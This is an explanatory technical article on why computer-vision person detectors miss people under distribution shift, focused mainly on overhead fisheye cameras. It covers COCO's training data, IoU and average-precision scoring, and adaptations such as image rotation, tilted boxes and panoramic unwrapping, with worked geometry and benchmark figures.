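# Why person detectors fail in unfamiliar conditions: camera angle, lighting, fog, smoke, clothing and background

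## What a person detector learns and how its misses are counted

A person detector is a computer vision model that draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Carmakers use these models to make cars brake for pedestrians, and others use them to monitor building sites and public places. Most detectors learned from photographs taken with a roughly level camera, in clear air and decent light. They miss people when the camera hangs from a ceiling, when the street is dark, or when the person wears something unusual.

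A detector can miss a person for two different reasons. The person may be clearly visible in the image but the model fails to recognize them, in which case more training can help. Or darkness or fog may have removed the evidence before the image reached the model, and training can't recover it. To tell these apart, one needs to know what a detector computes, which images it was trained on and how engineers score it.

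### From pixels to boxes

A classic detector is a neural network with three parts: the backbone, the neck and the head (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *COCO-O*). The backbone turns the image into feature maps, grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and shapes. The neck merges maps of different resolutions. The head uses the merged maps to compute where objects are and what they are.

For example, the widely used detector YOLOv8l processes an input of 640 by 640 pixels using grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, for small, medium and large objects respectively (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*). Each of the 8,400 cells predicts a box and a score for every class of object. Neighbouring cells tend to predict nearly the same box for the same person, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in an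 overlapping group and drops the others. Other designs produce the same kind of output differently. Two-stage detectors first pick out promising regions and then classify them, and some transformer-based detectors do without the clean-up step.

Engineers train the network on photographs in which annotators have drawn the correct boxes around people. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its proposed boxes come close to the drawn ones. The network learns whatever visual patterns separate people from everything else in those photographs, without being given a definition of a person. One such pattern is an upright outline with a head on top, which distinguishes people very well as long as the camera is level.

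Last, the system discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold set by the operator, often 0.5. At that threshold, a person whose best box scores 0.45 is missing from the output, just like a person who never got a box. A lower threshold recovers some of these low-scoring people but also lets in more boxes around objects mistaken for people, such as coat stands.

### The photographs in COCO

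Most general-purpose detectors learn from or compete on COCO. For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected 328,000 images, largely from Flickr, where amateur photographers post their pictures. They wanted cluttered everyday scenes, so they searched for pairs of things ("dog + car"), because a search for one thing mostly returns pictures in which it is large and centred. Paid online workers then outlined the objects. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 64,115 training images with people in them and 262,465 labelled people, or about four per image. In dense groups, the workers outlined ten to fifteen people and marked the rest as a crowd. Scoring ignores the crowd areas, so a detector is not penalised for missing people there.

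The cameras that took COCO's pictures were close to level. *Puffin-World* (2026) presents a model that estimates a camera's orientation from a single picture, and applies it to 28 image collections. For COCO, the median pitch is 4.0° below the horizontal, with a standard deviation of 15.0°, and the median sideways tilt is zero. The median vertical field of view is 32.5°. By comparison, a ceiling camera that points straight down has a pitch of 90° below the horizontal, and a fisheye lens covers about 180°. The COCO figures are estimates, but the model's median pitch error on four test sets was only about 0.5° to 1°, far too small to matter here. The cameras were close to level because photographers typically hold the camera with its top towards the sky or the ceiling, as *Snap Angle Prediction for 360° Panoramas* (2018) notes.

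Adding more photographs from the same kind of source does little to change this. Open Images has about 3.5 million labelled people, compared with about 250,000 in COCO, according to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018). Yet its median camera pitch in the *Puffin-World* survey is −1.1°, with almost the same spread as COCO's. WiderPerson, a collection made for pedestrian detection, has an even narrower spread, with a standard deviation of 5.8°.

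Lighting is harder to measure. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, estimated it from the camera settings stored with about 59% of COCO's files, assuming the photographer exposed each picture properly. They put 61% of the training photographs at high illumination (above 5,120 lux, meaning daylight), 27% in the middle and 12% at low illumination (up to 320 lux). A lit office can fall in the low group, so the group's size is a poor guide to how many photographs were taken at night. *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (2018) reports that less than 2% of the images in COCO and two other well-known collections are low-light, and its own low-light examples range from twilight to near darkness.

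Tsotsos and colleagues also ran four COCO-trained detectors on photographs grouped by exposure time and sensor sensitivity. Accuracy was steady across the common settings but fluctuated widely across the rare ones. Some of the rare groups contained very few images, so chance or the choice of objects may explain part of the fluctuation.

There is no comparable count for clothing. Lin and colleagues left hats, shoes and eyeglasses unlabelled because there were too many of them. The people in COCO probably wear mostly ordinary clothes, judging by where the pictures came from. Descriptions in *Visual Genome* (2016), another large collection of labelled photographs, suggest that ordinary postures are common too. The most common words for people's state are "standing" and "walking", though there is a surplus of skiers and surfers, which the paper attributes to the image source. *You Only Learn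 One Query* (2023) found about 65 men for every 35 women in COCO, with apparent ages mostly between 25 and 35. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that most of the 28,315 people it examined were lighter-skinned.

### Hits, misses and false boxes

Scoring a detector requires deciding whether a predicted box matches the true box around a person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The standard requirement for a match is an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. They share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, so the IoU is 0.54 and the prediction counts as a hit. If the predicted box is 40 pixels off, the IoU drops to 12,000 / 28,000 = 0.43, and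 the result counts as a false box plus a missed person, even though the detector clearly responded to somebody.

Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that contain a person.

Now put ten people in a scene. Suppose the detector returns twelve boxes. Nine of them match people, with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Three sit on other things and score 0.80, 0.40 and 0.22. The tenth person gets no box. What the operator sees depends on the threshold:

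| Threshold | Boxes kept | People found | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 75% |

Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. To calculate it, we go down the list from the highest score and record the precision so far each time a box lands on a new person. Here that gives 1 four times, then 5/6, 6/7, 7/8, 8/10 and 9/12, and a zero for the person the detector never found. The mean of these ten values is 0.81, or 0.82 if the sequence is smoothed first, as benchmarks usually do. COCO's headline figure, mAP, averages AP over all object classes and over a range of IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so a detector scores higher for drawing tight boxes as well as for finding people.

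AP depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same in unfamiliar conditions even when a system misses more people. Suppose a new camera halves every score in the example. The order is the same, so AP is still 0.81, but the best box now scores 0.475, and a system with its threshold fixed at 0.5 detects nobody. Estimating how many people an installed system will miss requires its recall at the threshold it uses.

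Even on familiar pictures, recall at a working threshold is lower than newcomers tend to expect. Zimmermann and colleagues tested YOLOv8l on COCO's validation photographs, which come from the same source as its training photographs. With the confidence threshold and the IoU requirement both at 0.5, the detector found 64.3% of the people. Small and half-hidden people are typically the hardest to detect. Low recall at a new site is therefore weak evidence that the site's conditions are responsible, unless somebody has measured the same detector at the same threshold on ordinary images.

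### Distribution shift and information loss

Let *x* be an image and *y* the correct set of boxes for it. The training photographs come from a joint distribution P_train(*x*, *y*), and the images the detector is used on come from P_use(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. Neural networks rest on the assumption that they are the same, but Mao and colleagues point out that this hardly ever holds in real applications.

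The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

P(*y*) describes how many people appear and where, and P(*x* | *y*) describes what a scene with those people looks like. Either can change without the other, and the consequences differ.

Suppose that only the number of people changes. A detector finds 90% of people and draws one false box per hundred frames. On a street with one person in every frame, a hundred frames bring 90 correct boxes and one false one, for a precision of 99%. Move it to a corridor where one person turns up per hundred frames, and the same stretch brings 0.9 correct boxes on average and one false one. Precision is now 47%, and the operator will probably complain about the detector, but its recall is still 90%. A change in P(*x* | *y*) is the dangerous kind for the people in front of the camera. As many of them walk past as before,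 but they look different from the people in the training photographs, and recall can collapse. (Many real moves change both factors at once.)

*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) tested YOLOv5x, a detector trained on COCO, on scenes with simulated people whose shapes did not look human. With all 80 COCO classes switched on, the detector mostly labelled the smaller target "dog", with high confidence, and only occasionally labelled a larger one "person". It drew a box in the right place, so it had located the target but misclassified its shape. The obvious remedy is to train on labelled examples of such shapes.

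An ordinary camera in an unlit cellar records the same black frame, apart from sensor noise, whether or not somebody is standing there. P(*x* | person) therefore equals P(*x* | nobody), and by Bayes' rule P(person | *x*) equals P(person), the estimate before seeing the frame. This information loss limits every possible model, even one trained on a million black frames, because frames with and without a person don't differ in any way that training could pick up. A lamp would help, as would a sensor that responds to something other than visible light.

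Many misses fall between these two cases, because haze weakens contrast well before it removes it completely. A rough check is to show the same image file to a human. If the viewer can point to the person, the image contains enough evidence and the model failed to use it. If the viewer can't, the check is inconclusive, because the file may contain differences in brightness too small to see on a screen.

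### Averages and silence

Even a severe failure can leave almost no trace in an overall score if the condition behind it is rare in the test set. Suppose a detector has a recall of 98% on 99% of the images and 40% on the remaining 1%, with equally many people per image. Its average recall is

0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 40% = 97.4%

Among 100,000 people, the detector misses 1,980 of the 99,000 in ordinary images (2%) and 600 of the 1,000 in images of the rare condition (60%). The rare condition raises the overall miss rate by 0.6 of a percentage point, from 2% to 2.6%. That increase could be mistaken for noise, even though the detector misses people in the rare condition thirty times as often.

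The rare images could be scored separately, but there may be too few of them for a reliable result. COCO's validation set has 2,693 photographs with people. If the estimate of under 2% for low-light images holds there too, fewer than 54 of them are dark. Conditions that are rare in the dataset can also be constant for a particular camera. A ceiling camera looks down on people in every frame, so the 40% figure applies to all of its images.

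A detector's output does not reveal when it has missed people. Zimmermann and colleagues call an empty result a silent failure if people are present. In an empty room, all 8,400 cells of YOLOv8l score below the threshold, so the list of boxes is empty. If the room is full of people whom the model fails to recognize, the scores also fall below the threshold and the list is again empty. Only boxes come with confidence scores, so an empty list gives no indication of how likely it is that nobody is there. False boxes are visible on a screen, where people can object to them. The easy response is to raise the threshold, which makes silent misses more frequent.

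When a detector finds nobody, the chance that somebody is there anyway depends on its recall, which the operator may not know. Suppose somebody is in the room one time in ten and the detector never draws false boxes. With a recall of 98%, that chance is 0.002 / 0.902, or about 0.2%. With a recall of 40%, it is 0.06 / 0.96, or a little over 6%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so Zimmermann and colleagues train a second model solely to predict when the first has missed somebody.

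## Ceiling cameras: why detectors trained on side views miss people

SCW, a supplier of security cameras, says in *Person Detection* that its person detector works well "from a horizontal perspective" but will not work on a camera that points straight down at a doorway. The detector learned from images of people seen from the front, back, side and three-quarter view, and it responds to an upright human outline. SCW also says that a fixed wide-angle camera loses much of its accuracy at a height of 8 to 9 feet (2.4 to 2.7 m), and that detection becomes nearly impossible above 15 feet (4.6 m). It gives no test results for these limits, but it has little reason to understate its own product's performance.

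Ceilings are nevertheless a popular place for cameras. Konrad, Cokbas and colleagues (2024), in *Overhead fisheye cameras for indoor monitoring*, give two reasons: a single camera with a fisheye lens can cover a large area, and people block each other much less when the camera is above them. But people in these images look very different from those in COCO.

### The view from three metres up

Suppose a camera hangs 3 m above the floor, pointing straight down, and the person in the room is 1.7 m tall. The top of the person's head is 1.3 m below the lens, and the feet are 3 m below it. *Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Top-View Fisheye Images* (Chiang, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses the same camera and person heights to calculate how large people appear in different parts of the image.

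If the person stands directly under the camera, the image shows little more than a head and shoulders. Now let the person step 2 m to the side. The line from the camera to the feet makes an angle with the vertical of

arctan(2 / 3) = 33.7°

and the line to the top of the head makes an angle of

arctan(2 / 1.3) = 57.0°

A point at a larger angle lands farther from the centre of the image, so a standing person's head appears farther out than their feet. This is true wherever the person stands, so people point outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Somebody at the top of the image appears upright, somebody at the right-hand edge appears to lie sideways, and somebody at the bottom appears upside down.

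How far a point lands from the image centre depends on the lens. *Segmentation-Based Bounding Box Generation for Omnidirectional Pedestrian Detection* (Tamura and Yoshinaga, 2021) gives the two standard formulas, where *f* is the focal length and θ is the point's angle from the optical axis. For an ordinary (rectilinear) lens, which keeps straight lines straight, the distance is *r* = *f* tan θ. For an idealized fisheye lens, it is *r* = *f*θ, with θ in radians.

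Under the ordinary lens, the feet of our person land at 0.67*f* and the head at 1.54*f*. Magnification is inversely proportional to the depth below the camera, so it is 3 / 1.3 = 2.3 times greater at the head than at the feet, and the body appears to taper from broad shoulders to tiny feet. In a level photograph from 5 m away, this ratio is close to one because the head and feet are at nearly the same distance from the camera.

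An ordinary lens would need a field of view of about 114° to guarantee that this head is in the picture. Konrad and colleagues put the usual range for surveillance cameras at 60° to 100°. Even at 100°, the head passes out of the side of the picture once the person is more than 1.5 m (1.3 × tan 50°) from the point below the camera. A fisheye lens keeps the whole person in view and reduces the taper. At 2 m, the magnification across the body is only 1.7 times as large at the head as at the feet.

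The table gives the angles at other distances, and the length of the person in a fisheye image 1,024 pixels across.

| Distance to the side | Angle to feet | Angle to head | Length in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0° | 0° | head and shoulders only |
| 1 m | 18.4° | 37.6° | 109 pixels |
| 2 m | 33.7° | 57.0° | 132 pixels |
| 4 m | 53.1° | 72.0° | 107 pixels |
| 6 m | 63.4° | 77.8° | 82 pixels |
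| 10 m | 73.3° | 82.6° | 53 pixels |

A standing person appears longest at about 2 m from the camera. Farther out, the view starts to resemble an ordinary photograph. At 6 m, the line from the camera to the middle of the body slopes only 20° below the horizontal, which is about one standard deviation from the median pitch of COCO's cameras. But at that distance the figure is fairly small, and in most parts of the image it is still tilted or upside down.

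### Four causes

Yu, Perez Grassi and Hirtz (2023), in *Applications of Deep Learning for Top-View Omnidirectional Imaging*, name three obstacles for detectors trained on ordinary photographs. Standing people point outwards in the image, the fisheye lens deforms them, and a person directly under the camera looks unfamiliar because the body is foreshortened and limbs are hidden.

Rotating a picture leaves the person's head, arms and legs visible, but the detector fails because it learned a pattern with the head on top. Even a modest tilt can cause trouble. SCW's *How to Diagnose a Camera Out of Use Case* describes a rotated camera whose detector recognized people only once they had come close. By then they were opening the door, which blocked the camera's view.

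A ceiling camera foreshortens a standing person, just as a pencil looks shorter when its tip points at your eye. A person standing 1 m from the point directly below the camera appears less than half as long as in a side view from the same distance. The legs, trunk and head crowd together, and the tall, narrow outline becomes a compact blob.

Seen from above, a person's head and shoulders also hide the legs and much of the trunk. A human can usually still recognize the person, but a detector has more difficulty. SCW warns that detections become much less accurate when less than 80% of a person is in view, and almost impossible below 40%. In one of its examples, the detector labelled a person close to a steeply angled camera as a vehicle.

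Fisheye lenses distort the image by curving most straight lines. Konrad and colleagues explain that a line stays straight only if it lies in a plane that is perpendicular to the sensor and passes through its centre. For a camera pointing straight down, these are the vertical planes through the camera. A standing person lies along one of them, so the body stays straight, but an outstretched arm or a person lying on the floor can look curved. Ordinary lenses also distort at such wide angles. At 57° from the vertical, an ordinary lens would make a round head look 1.8 times as long as it is wide, whereas a fisheye lens would change its proportions by a factor of only 1.2.

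Replacing the fisheye lens with an ordinary one removes the bending, but people still appear rotated and foreshortened, with some limbs hidden, because the camera is still overhead. The typical person in the picture may even be harder to recognize, since the narrower view leaves out distant people, who look most like the ones in COCO.

### Three collections of overhead video

Many of the tests use three collections of labelled video from overhead fisheye cameras, assembled by researchers at Boston University. The researchers recorded HABBOF and CEPDOF themselves, with cameras 3.15 m above the floor, close to the height in the example. They took the videos for WEPDTOF from YouTube. The figures in the table come from the paper *WEPDTOF*, by Tezcan, Duan and colleagues, and the room descriptions come partly from Konrad and colleagues.

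| Collection | Places | Clips | Frames | Different people | People per frame | Hard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HABBOF | computer lab, conference room | 4 | 5,837 | 9 | 2–5 | sitting people, changing light |
| CEPDOF | one classroom | 8 | 25,504 | 17 | 1–13 | crowding, rare poses, hidden people, people on a screen, low light |
| WEPDTOF | 14 scenes, including offices, shops, a warehouse and a kindergarten | 16 | 10,544 | 188 | 1–35 | camouflage, hidden people, tiny people, children, cropped views |

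The number of frames is a poor guide to variety. CEPDOF has the most frames, but they show the same 17 people in the same classroom, often a fraction of a second apart. In HABBOF and CEPDOF, people also followed instructions, such as entering a room, walking around and leaving. WEPDTOF is much more varied, but some of its difficulties occur in only one video. For example, only the kindergarten video has children, so a low score on it could just as well come from the crowding or the camera as from the children.

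WEPDTOF also leaves out some of the people who are hardest to detect. Tezcan and colleagues excluded areas near the rim of the image where people were so small and close together that annotators could hardly label them accurately. This is probably the clearest case of information loss under a ceiling camera, because the lens squeezes each person into too few pixels for even a human to separate them easily.

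All three collections use tilted boxes that follow the body, but an ordinary detector can only draw upright ones, which affects its scores. If the true box is 120 pixels long and 50 wide, at an angle of 45°, the smallest upright box that encloses it is about 120 by 120 pixels. The IoU is then 6,000 / 14,450 = 0.42, which is too low for a match. (If the body leaves the corners of the tilted box empty, a tighter upright box can reach about 0.56 and pass.) Similarly, Tamura and Yoshinaga found that one of their detectors, trained on loosely fitting boxes, lost accuracy once the angle exceeded 15°, which they attribute to the fit of the boxes. A low score on overhead images can therefore overstate how many people a detector fails to recognize.

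### Scores without overhead training

The main comparisons on these collections leave out the obvious baseline, a detector trained on COCO and applied to the unmodified fisheye image. Tamura and Yoshinaga show such a detector only in a picture, where it tends to find just the people who appear nearly upright. Konrad and colleagues write that standard detectors perform poorly on these images, but they score only methods adapted to the overhead view. A plain detector would presumably do worse than these, but how much worse is unknown.

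Tamura and Yoshinaga come closest to providing the missing baseline. They built several adapted detectors on the same underlying model and trained them all only on COCO photographs. The table shows each detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

| Adaptation | HABBOF | CEPDOF |
|---|---|---|
| Fisheye image unwrapped into several ordinary views | 59.8 | 49.4 |
| Rotated training photographs | 86.6 | 69.8 |
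| Rotated photographs, predicted box angles | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| Rotated photographs, predicted angles, tighter boxes | 92.0 | 76.6 |
| Rotated photographs, predicted angles, tighter boxes, imitation fisheye distortion | 92.4 | 77.5 |

Missed people explain only part of the poor result for unwrapping. The views overlap, so the detector often draws extra boxes around the same person, and Tamura and Yoshinaga had to estimate the camera's calibration. The other rows are more informative. A detector trained without overhead images can reach an AP of about 90 on HABBOF if its training includes rotated people. Imitating the fisheye distortion adds less than one point on either dataset, which suggests that distortion is a minor cause. This evidence is limited, though, because ordinary photographs have too narrow a field of view to imitate the strong distortion near the rim. Scores on CEPDOF are lower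 partly because it includes low-light videos.

A method that Li and colleagues published in 2019 gives better evidence about rotation. It rotates the fisheye image in 15° steps and, at each step, runs a detector on the part where people appear upright. According to Boston University's *RAPiD*, the detector was trained only on COCO. Konrad and colleagues report that the method averages an AP of 88.7 and a recall of 84% across HABBOF, CEPDOF and a third set of staged recordings. So an ordinary detector finds most of the people in these rooms once they appear upright, which means the original image must contain enough information to detect them.

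Rotating the image doesn't help with people directly below the camera, because they don't look upright at any rotation. Tamura and Yoshinaga measured AP at different distances from the centre of the image, using staged recordings from another laboratory. Even their best detector scored relatively low at the centre, where only heads and parts of bodies are visible, and at the edge, where people are tiny. Yu and colleagues note that unwrapping the image also fails for people directly under the camera, because the detector was never trained on such views.

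Real rooms are harder for detectors than staged ones. On WEPDTOF, the method of Li and colleagues dropped to an AP of 69.8 and a recall of 64%. An earlier detector by Tamura and colleagues, trained on rotated photographs, reached an AP of 59.8 and a recall of 51%. RAPiD, which Tezcan and colleagues had also trained on overhead images, reached an AP of 72.0 but still missed about a third of the people. Recall was measured at the confidence threshold that best balanced precision and recall on a separate group of videos. Since RAPiD's training images showed plenty of people from above, the viewpoint alone can't explain its misses. Hidden people, camouflage and small size must account for many of them.

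Detectors did far worse on small people than on any other group. Tezcan and colleagues count a person as small if the box covers at most 1,200 pixels when the image is scaled to 1,024 by 1,024, which in the geometry above is roughly a standing person 10 m away. No method in their comparison got above an AP of 20.9 on small people, compared with 60 to 78 on larger people.

More recent work still focuses on detectors trained on overhead images. *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* (2025) compares methods that were all trained on fisheye images. All scored lower on WEPDTOF than on CEPDOF, which the paper attributes to WEPDTOF having more scenes. *PMOF* (2026) tests overhead cameras inside vehicles. A model trained on CEPDOF's classroom images reached an AP of 74.5 and a recall of 70% on the in-vehicle images. When trained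 on in-vehicle images instead, it reached 89.9 and 81%. Training on overhead views evidently helps less when the surroundings differ from those in the training images.

### Between level and straight down

Many cameras point down at an angle, from a wall or a drone. As a rule of thumb, SCW says its detector becomes unreliable when the camera looks "downwards more than outwards", which would put the limit at about 45°. SCW gives no measurements to show whether accuracy drops suddenly at that point or falls gradually before it.

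Drone footage provides some evidence, this time from plain detectors. In *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) flew a drone at altitudes of 15 to 50 m, in circles with radii of 20 to 50 m, around people who were standing, kneeling or lying face down. They pitched the camera 22.5°, 45° or 67.5° below the horizontal. A pitch of 22.5° is a little over one standard deviation from the median pitch estimated for COCO's photographs, and 67.5° is more than four.

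Shen and colleagues tested three small COCO-trained versions of YOLOv5 on about 4,100 of these frames. The smallest version did fairly well at low altitudes and failed at high ones. Further training on a mixture of computer-generated images and drone footage of mannequins raised its AP by about 30 points, so COCO training alone had left the network well short of what it could achieve.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, because people also look smaller as the drone climbs. On a circle with a radius of 20 m, a drone at an altitude of 15 m is 25 m from the people and looks down at them at 37° below the horizontal. At 50 m, it is 54 m away and the angle is 68°. With the camera that Shen and colleagues used, a standing person's height in the image drops from about 85 pixels to about 18. The greater distance and the foreshortening each reduce it by a little more than half. A detector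 could fail on the 18-pixel figure simply because it is small.

All three plain detectors found standing people much more accurately than people lying face down, for whom accuracy was very low. Shen and colleagues point out that about 85% of the people in COCO are standing. They trained the smallest detector on mixtures that included computer-generated people, leaving out one posture at a time. When they left out people lying down, the detector's accuracy on real people lying down fell drastically, while its results for standing and kneeling people barely changed. The real images were the same in both cases, so they must have contained usable evidence of the people lying down, which the detector could use only after training on that posture.

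A fisheye image also contains a range of viewing angles, one for each ring around the centre. The low scores Tamura and Yoshinaga reported at the centre fit the idea that steep views are the hardest. Their low scores at the edge, where the view is almost level, show again that a person's size in the image can hinder detection.

Testing whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at some angle requires varying the angle while holding distance and image resolution constant. The *Archangel* flight plan includes two positions that nearly meet this condition. At an altitude of 15 m and a radius of 50 m, the drone views people from 52 m away at an angle of 17°. At an altitude of 50 m and a radius of 20 m, it views them from 54 m away at an angle of 68°. Shen and colleagues discuss their results by altitude and radius and don't single out this comparison, so it remains unclear whether the decline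 is gradual or sudden.

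## Methods for detecting people from above

The simplest way to detect people from above is to change the image so that they appear upright, because an ordinary detector can then find most of them. Engineers can also build a detector that handles people at any angle, or train one on overhead images, which someone must first record and label. Most newer methods combine two or more of these approaches.

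### Cutting the image into upright views

In *Improved Person Detection on Omnidirectional Images with Non-maxima Suppression*, Seidel, Apitzsch and Hirtz (2018) cut each fisheye image into heavily overlapping patches that look like ordinary photographs. They ran YOLOv2, a standard detector, on each patch and merged the resulting boxes.

To make a patch, the software simulates an ordinary camera at the position of the fisheye lens. For each pixel of the simulated picture, it calculates the direction the light would come from, finds the point in the fisheye image that recorded light from that direction, and copies its colour. In the earlier example, the person stands 2 m to the side of a camera 3 m above the floor, with the feet at 33.7° from the vertical and the head at 57.0°. If the simulated camera points outwards at 45°, the feet appear about 11° below the centre of the picture and the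 head 12° above it. The person is now upright and free of fisheye distortion, but still foreshortened, because the line of sight slopes down as steeply as before.

The patches overlap so that a person cut in two by the edge of one patch appears whole in another, so the detector often finds the same person several times. Ordinary non-maximum suppression deletes the extra boxes, but it can also delete the box of someone standing nearby. Seidel and colleagues therefore tried a soft version, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. With a penalty that grows smoothly with the overlap, they reached an AP of 64.4 on PIROPO, a collection of indoor recordings, and 77.6 on their own Flat dataset.

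This method needs no overhead training images, but it needs the camera's calibration and a lot of computing. According to *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images*, it takes 2,519 billion operations per image, about 20 times what YOLOv2 needs to process the whole fisheye image once. *Large-Scale Person Detection and Localization using Overhead Fisheye Cameras* reports a recall of only 39.5% for it on CEPDOF, the classroom videos from Boston University. The method draws upright boxes and CEPDOF has tilted ones, so some of these misses are probably people it found but boxed badly.

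Li and colleagues' method, which rotates the whole image in 15° steps, reached a recall of 65.4% in the same comparison. But it runs its detector 24 times per image, and the more accurate of its two versions processed 0.2 images per second when Boston University tested it on a modest graphics card.

Neither method can recover a limb that was hidden from the camera, because both only rearrange light that reached the one lens. For example, a person standing directly under a camera 3 m above the floor might have shoulders 0.45 m across and 1.4 m above the floor. The shoulders are then 1.6 m below the lens and hide a strip of floor 0.45 × 3 / 1.6 = 0.84 m wide. Both legs are normally inside that strip, so aiming a simulated camera at them just produces another picture of the shoulders. The image has no information about the legs, but it still shows the head and shoulders, and a detector can learn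 to recognize a person from those.

### Boxes that turn with the body

Training a detector on rotated photographs avoids the need to rotate each image when the detector is used. In 2019, Tamura, Horiguchi and Murakami rotated COCO's photographs along with their labelled boxes and used them to train YOLOv2. Their detector handles people at any angle and processes each fisheye image only once. It sets the angle of each box from its position, with the long side pointing away from the image centre. This suits people who are standing, but researchers at Boston University note that the detector often misses people in other postures.

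Tilted boxes are useful because upright boxes fit tilted people poorly. For example, suppose a person fits in a 1.7 by 0.5 m box that appears tilted by 45°. The smallest upright box that encloses it measures (1.7 + 0.5) × cos 45° = 1.56 m on each side, giving an area of 2.42 m². The tilted box fills only 0.85 m² of that area, or 35%, and the rest contains floor, furniture or other people.

The extra space can make the system discard a person the network has already detected. If two such people stand side by side with their centres 0.4 m apart, their tilted boxes have an IoU of 0.11, but their upright boxes have an IoU of 0.50. Non-maximum suppression commonly treats boxes as duplicates from around that value, so it may delete one person's box. However, the overlap between tilted boxes is harder to calculate because it can have up to eight sides. Tamura and Yoshinaga avoided the problem by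 switching to Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector that does not need non-maximum suppression.

Boston University's detector RAPiD drops the assumption that everyone is standing. For each box, it predicts the centre, width, height and confidence score, plus an angle. The angle is awkward to learn because a rectangle looks the same after half a turn. Suppose the true angle is −89° and the network predicts 89°. The two boxes differ by only 2°, but simple subtraction gives an error of 178°, and training would then push the network away from a nearly perfect answer. RAPiD instead measures the error as

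error = | ((predicted − true − 90°) mod 180°) − 90° |

In the example, this is |(88° mod 180°) − 90°| = 2°.

Swapping a box's width and height and rotating it 90° also leaves it unchanged, so the labels always count the shorter side as the width. The network can predict angles from −180° to 180°, twice the range that the labels use. If the true angle is −80° and the prediction is 80°, the shortest correction is to increase the prediction to 100°, which describes the same box as −80°. With the narrower range, the prediction would get stuck at 90°.

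To test these choices, researchers at Boston University trained several versions on COCO and on MW-R, another set of overhead fisheye videos, and tested them on HABBOF and CEPDOF. The version that took the angle from the box's position reached an AP of 85.9, and the version that predicted the angle with an ordinary error measure reached 86.0. The version with the new measure and the wider range reached 88.9. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

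### Training on overhead images

In the same experiment, extra training on overhead images from MW-R raised the AP of the version that took angles from position by 4.7 points, from 81.2 to 85.9.

In *OmniPD*, Yu, Seidel and Hirtz (2022) took two COCO-trained detectors, a light one and a heavier one, and trained each further on ordinary photographs, overhead fisheye images or both. In every case, they also rotated some images by 90° or flipped them upside down. They tested the detectors on 1,735 overhead images from sources they hadn't used for training. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5.

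| Further training | Images | Light detector | Heavier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 13,775 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| Overhead images | 8,567 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Both | 12,759 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Both, with the feature layers frozen | 12,759 | 69.3 | 74.0 |

Training on overhead images alone worked no better than training on ordinary ones, while training on a mixture of the two added 11 to 16 points. The overhead images came from only two sources, one of them a single camera. The mixture probably worked better because the detector learned the viewpoint from the overhead images, and the ordinary photographs made up for how few people and backgrounds those images showed.

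In the last row, Yu and colleagues froze the layers that turn pixels into features, and almost all of the gain disappeared. Evidently the visual patterns learned from level photographs had to change, and adjusting the final decision wasn't enough. The absolute scores are probably a little high, because they report each model's best result during training, apparently chosen on the test images. The detectors are fast, at 28 and 38 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card.

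Yang and colleagues collected a far more varied dataset, LOAF, which has 42,942 fisheye images from about 50 places, most of them outdoors, with 457,762 labelled people. The camera hung 2.5 to 4 m above the ground. The images show 10.5 people on average and 65 at most.

They also built a transformer-based detector and trained it to be rotation-equivariant, meaning that if the image turns by some angle, the predicted boxes should turn by the same angle. During training, they rotated the network's feature map by a random angle and penalized the network when its boxes didn't match labels rotated by the same angle. On LOAF's validation images, this raised mAP from 43.1 to 47.4, while training on rotated copies of the images raised it to 45.6. Both methods helped even though the people in LOAF already pointed in every direction. These figures are much lower than AP at an IoU of 0.5 because mAP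 also rewards tight boxes.

### Panoramas and distant people

The detector of Yang and colleagues had an mAP of only 12.6 for people more than 20 m away, compared with 66.1 for people within 10 m. Two thirds of the labelled people in LOAF's test images are more than 20 m away.

*Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* unrolls the fisheye image into a panorama. Compass direction runs from left to right, and the angle from the vertical increases from the bottom edge, directly under the camera, to the horizon at the top. Every standing person then appears upright, so a detector needs only one pass over a single picture. The conversion assumes a standard type of fisheye lens, so it works without calibration but may not match the actual lens exactly.

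In a panorama, people shrink predictably towards the top. Seen from a camera 3 m up, a person 1.7 m tall spans 6.4° at 15 m and 3.2° at 30 m, or 54 and 28 pixels when 768 pixels cover the full 90°. The head also appears half as far below the horizon at 30 m as at 15 m, so a person's size is roughly proportional to the head's distance from the top edge.

The method uses this regularity inside its network, a transformer that scores the significance of each part of the image and merges low-scoring parts to save computation. Large people produce many high scores, so small people risk being merged into the background. To prevent this, the method covers the panorama with square tiles that shrink towards the top, roughly as the people do. It then doubles the highest score in each tile so that a small person still has a high peak score.

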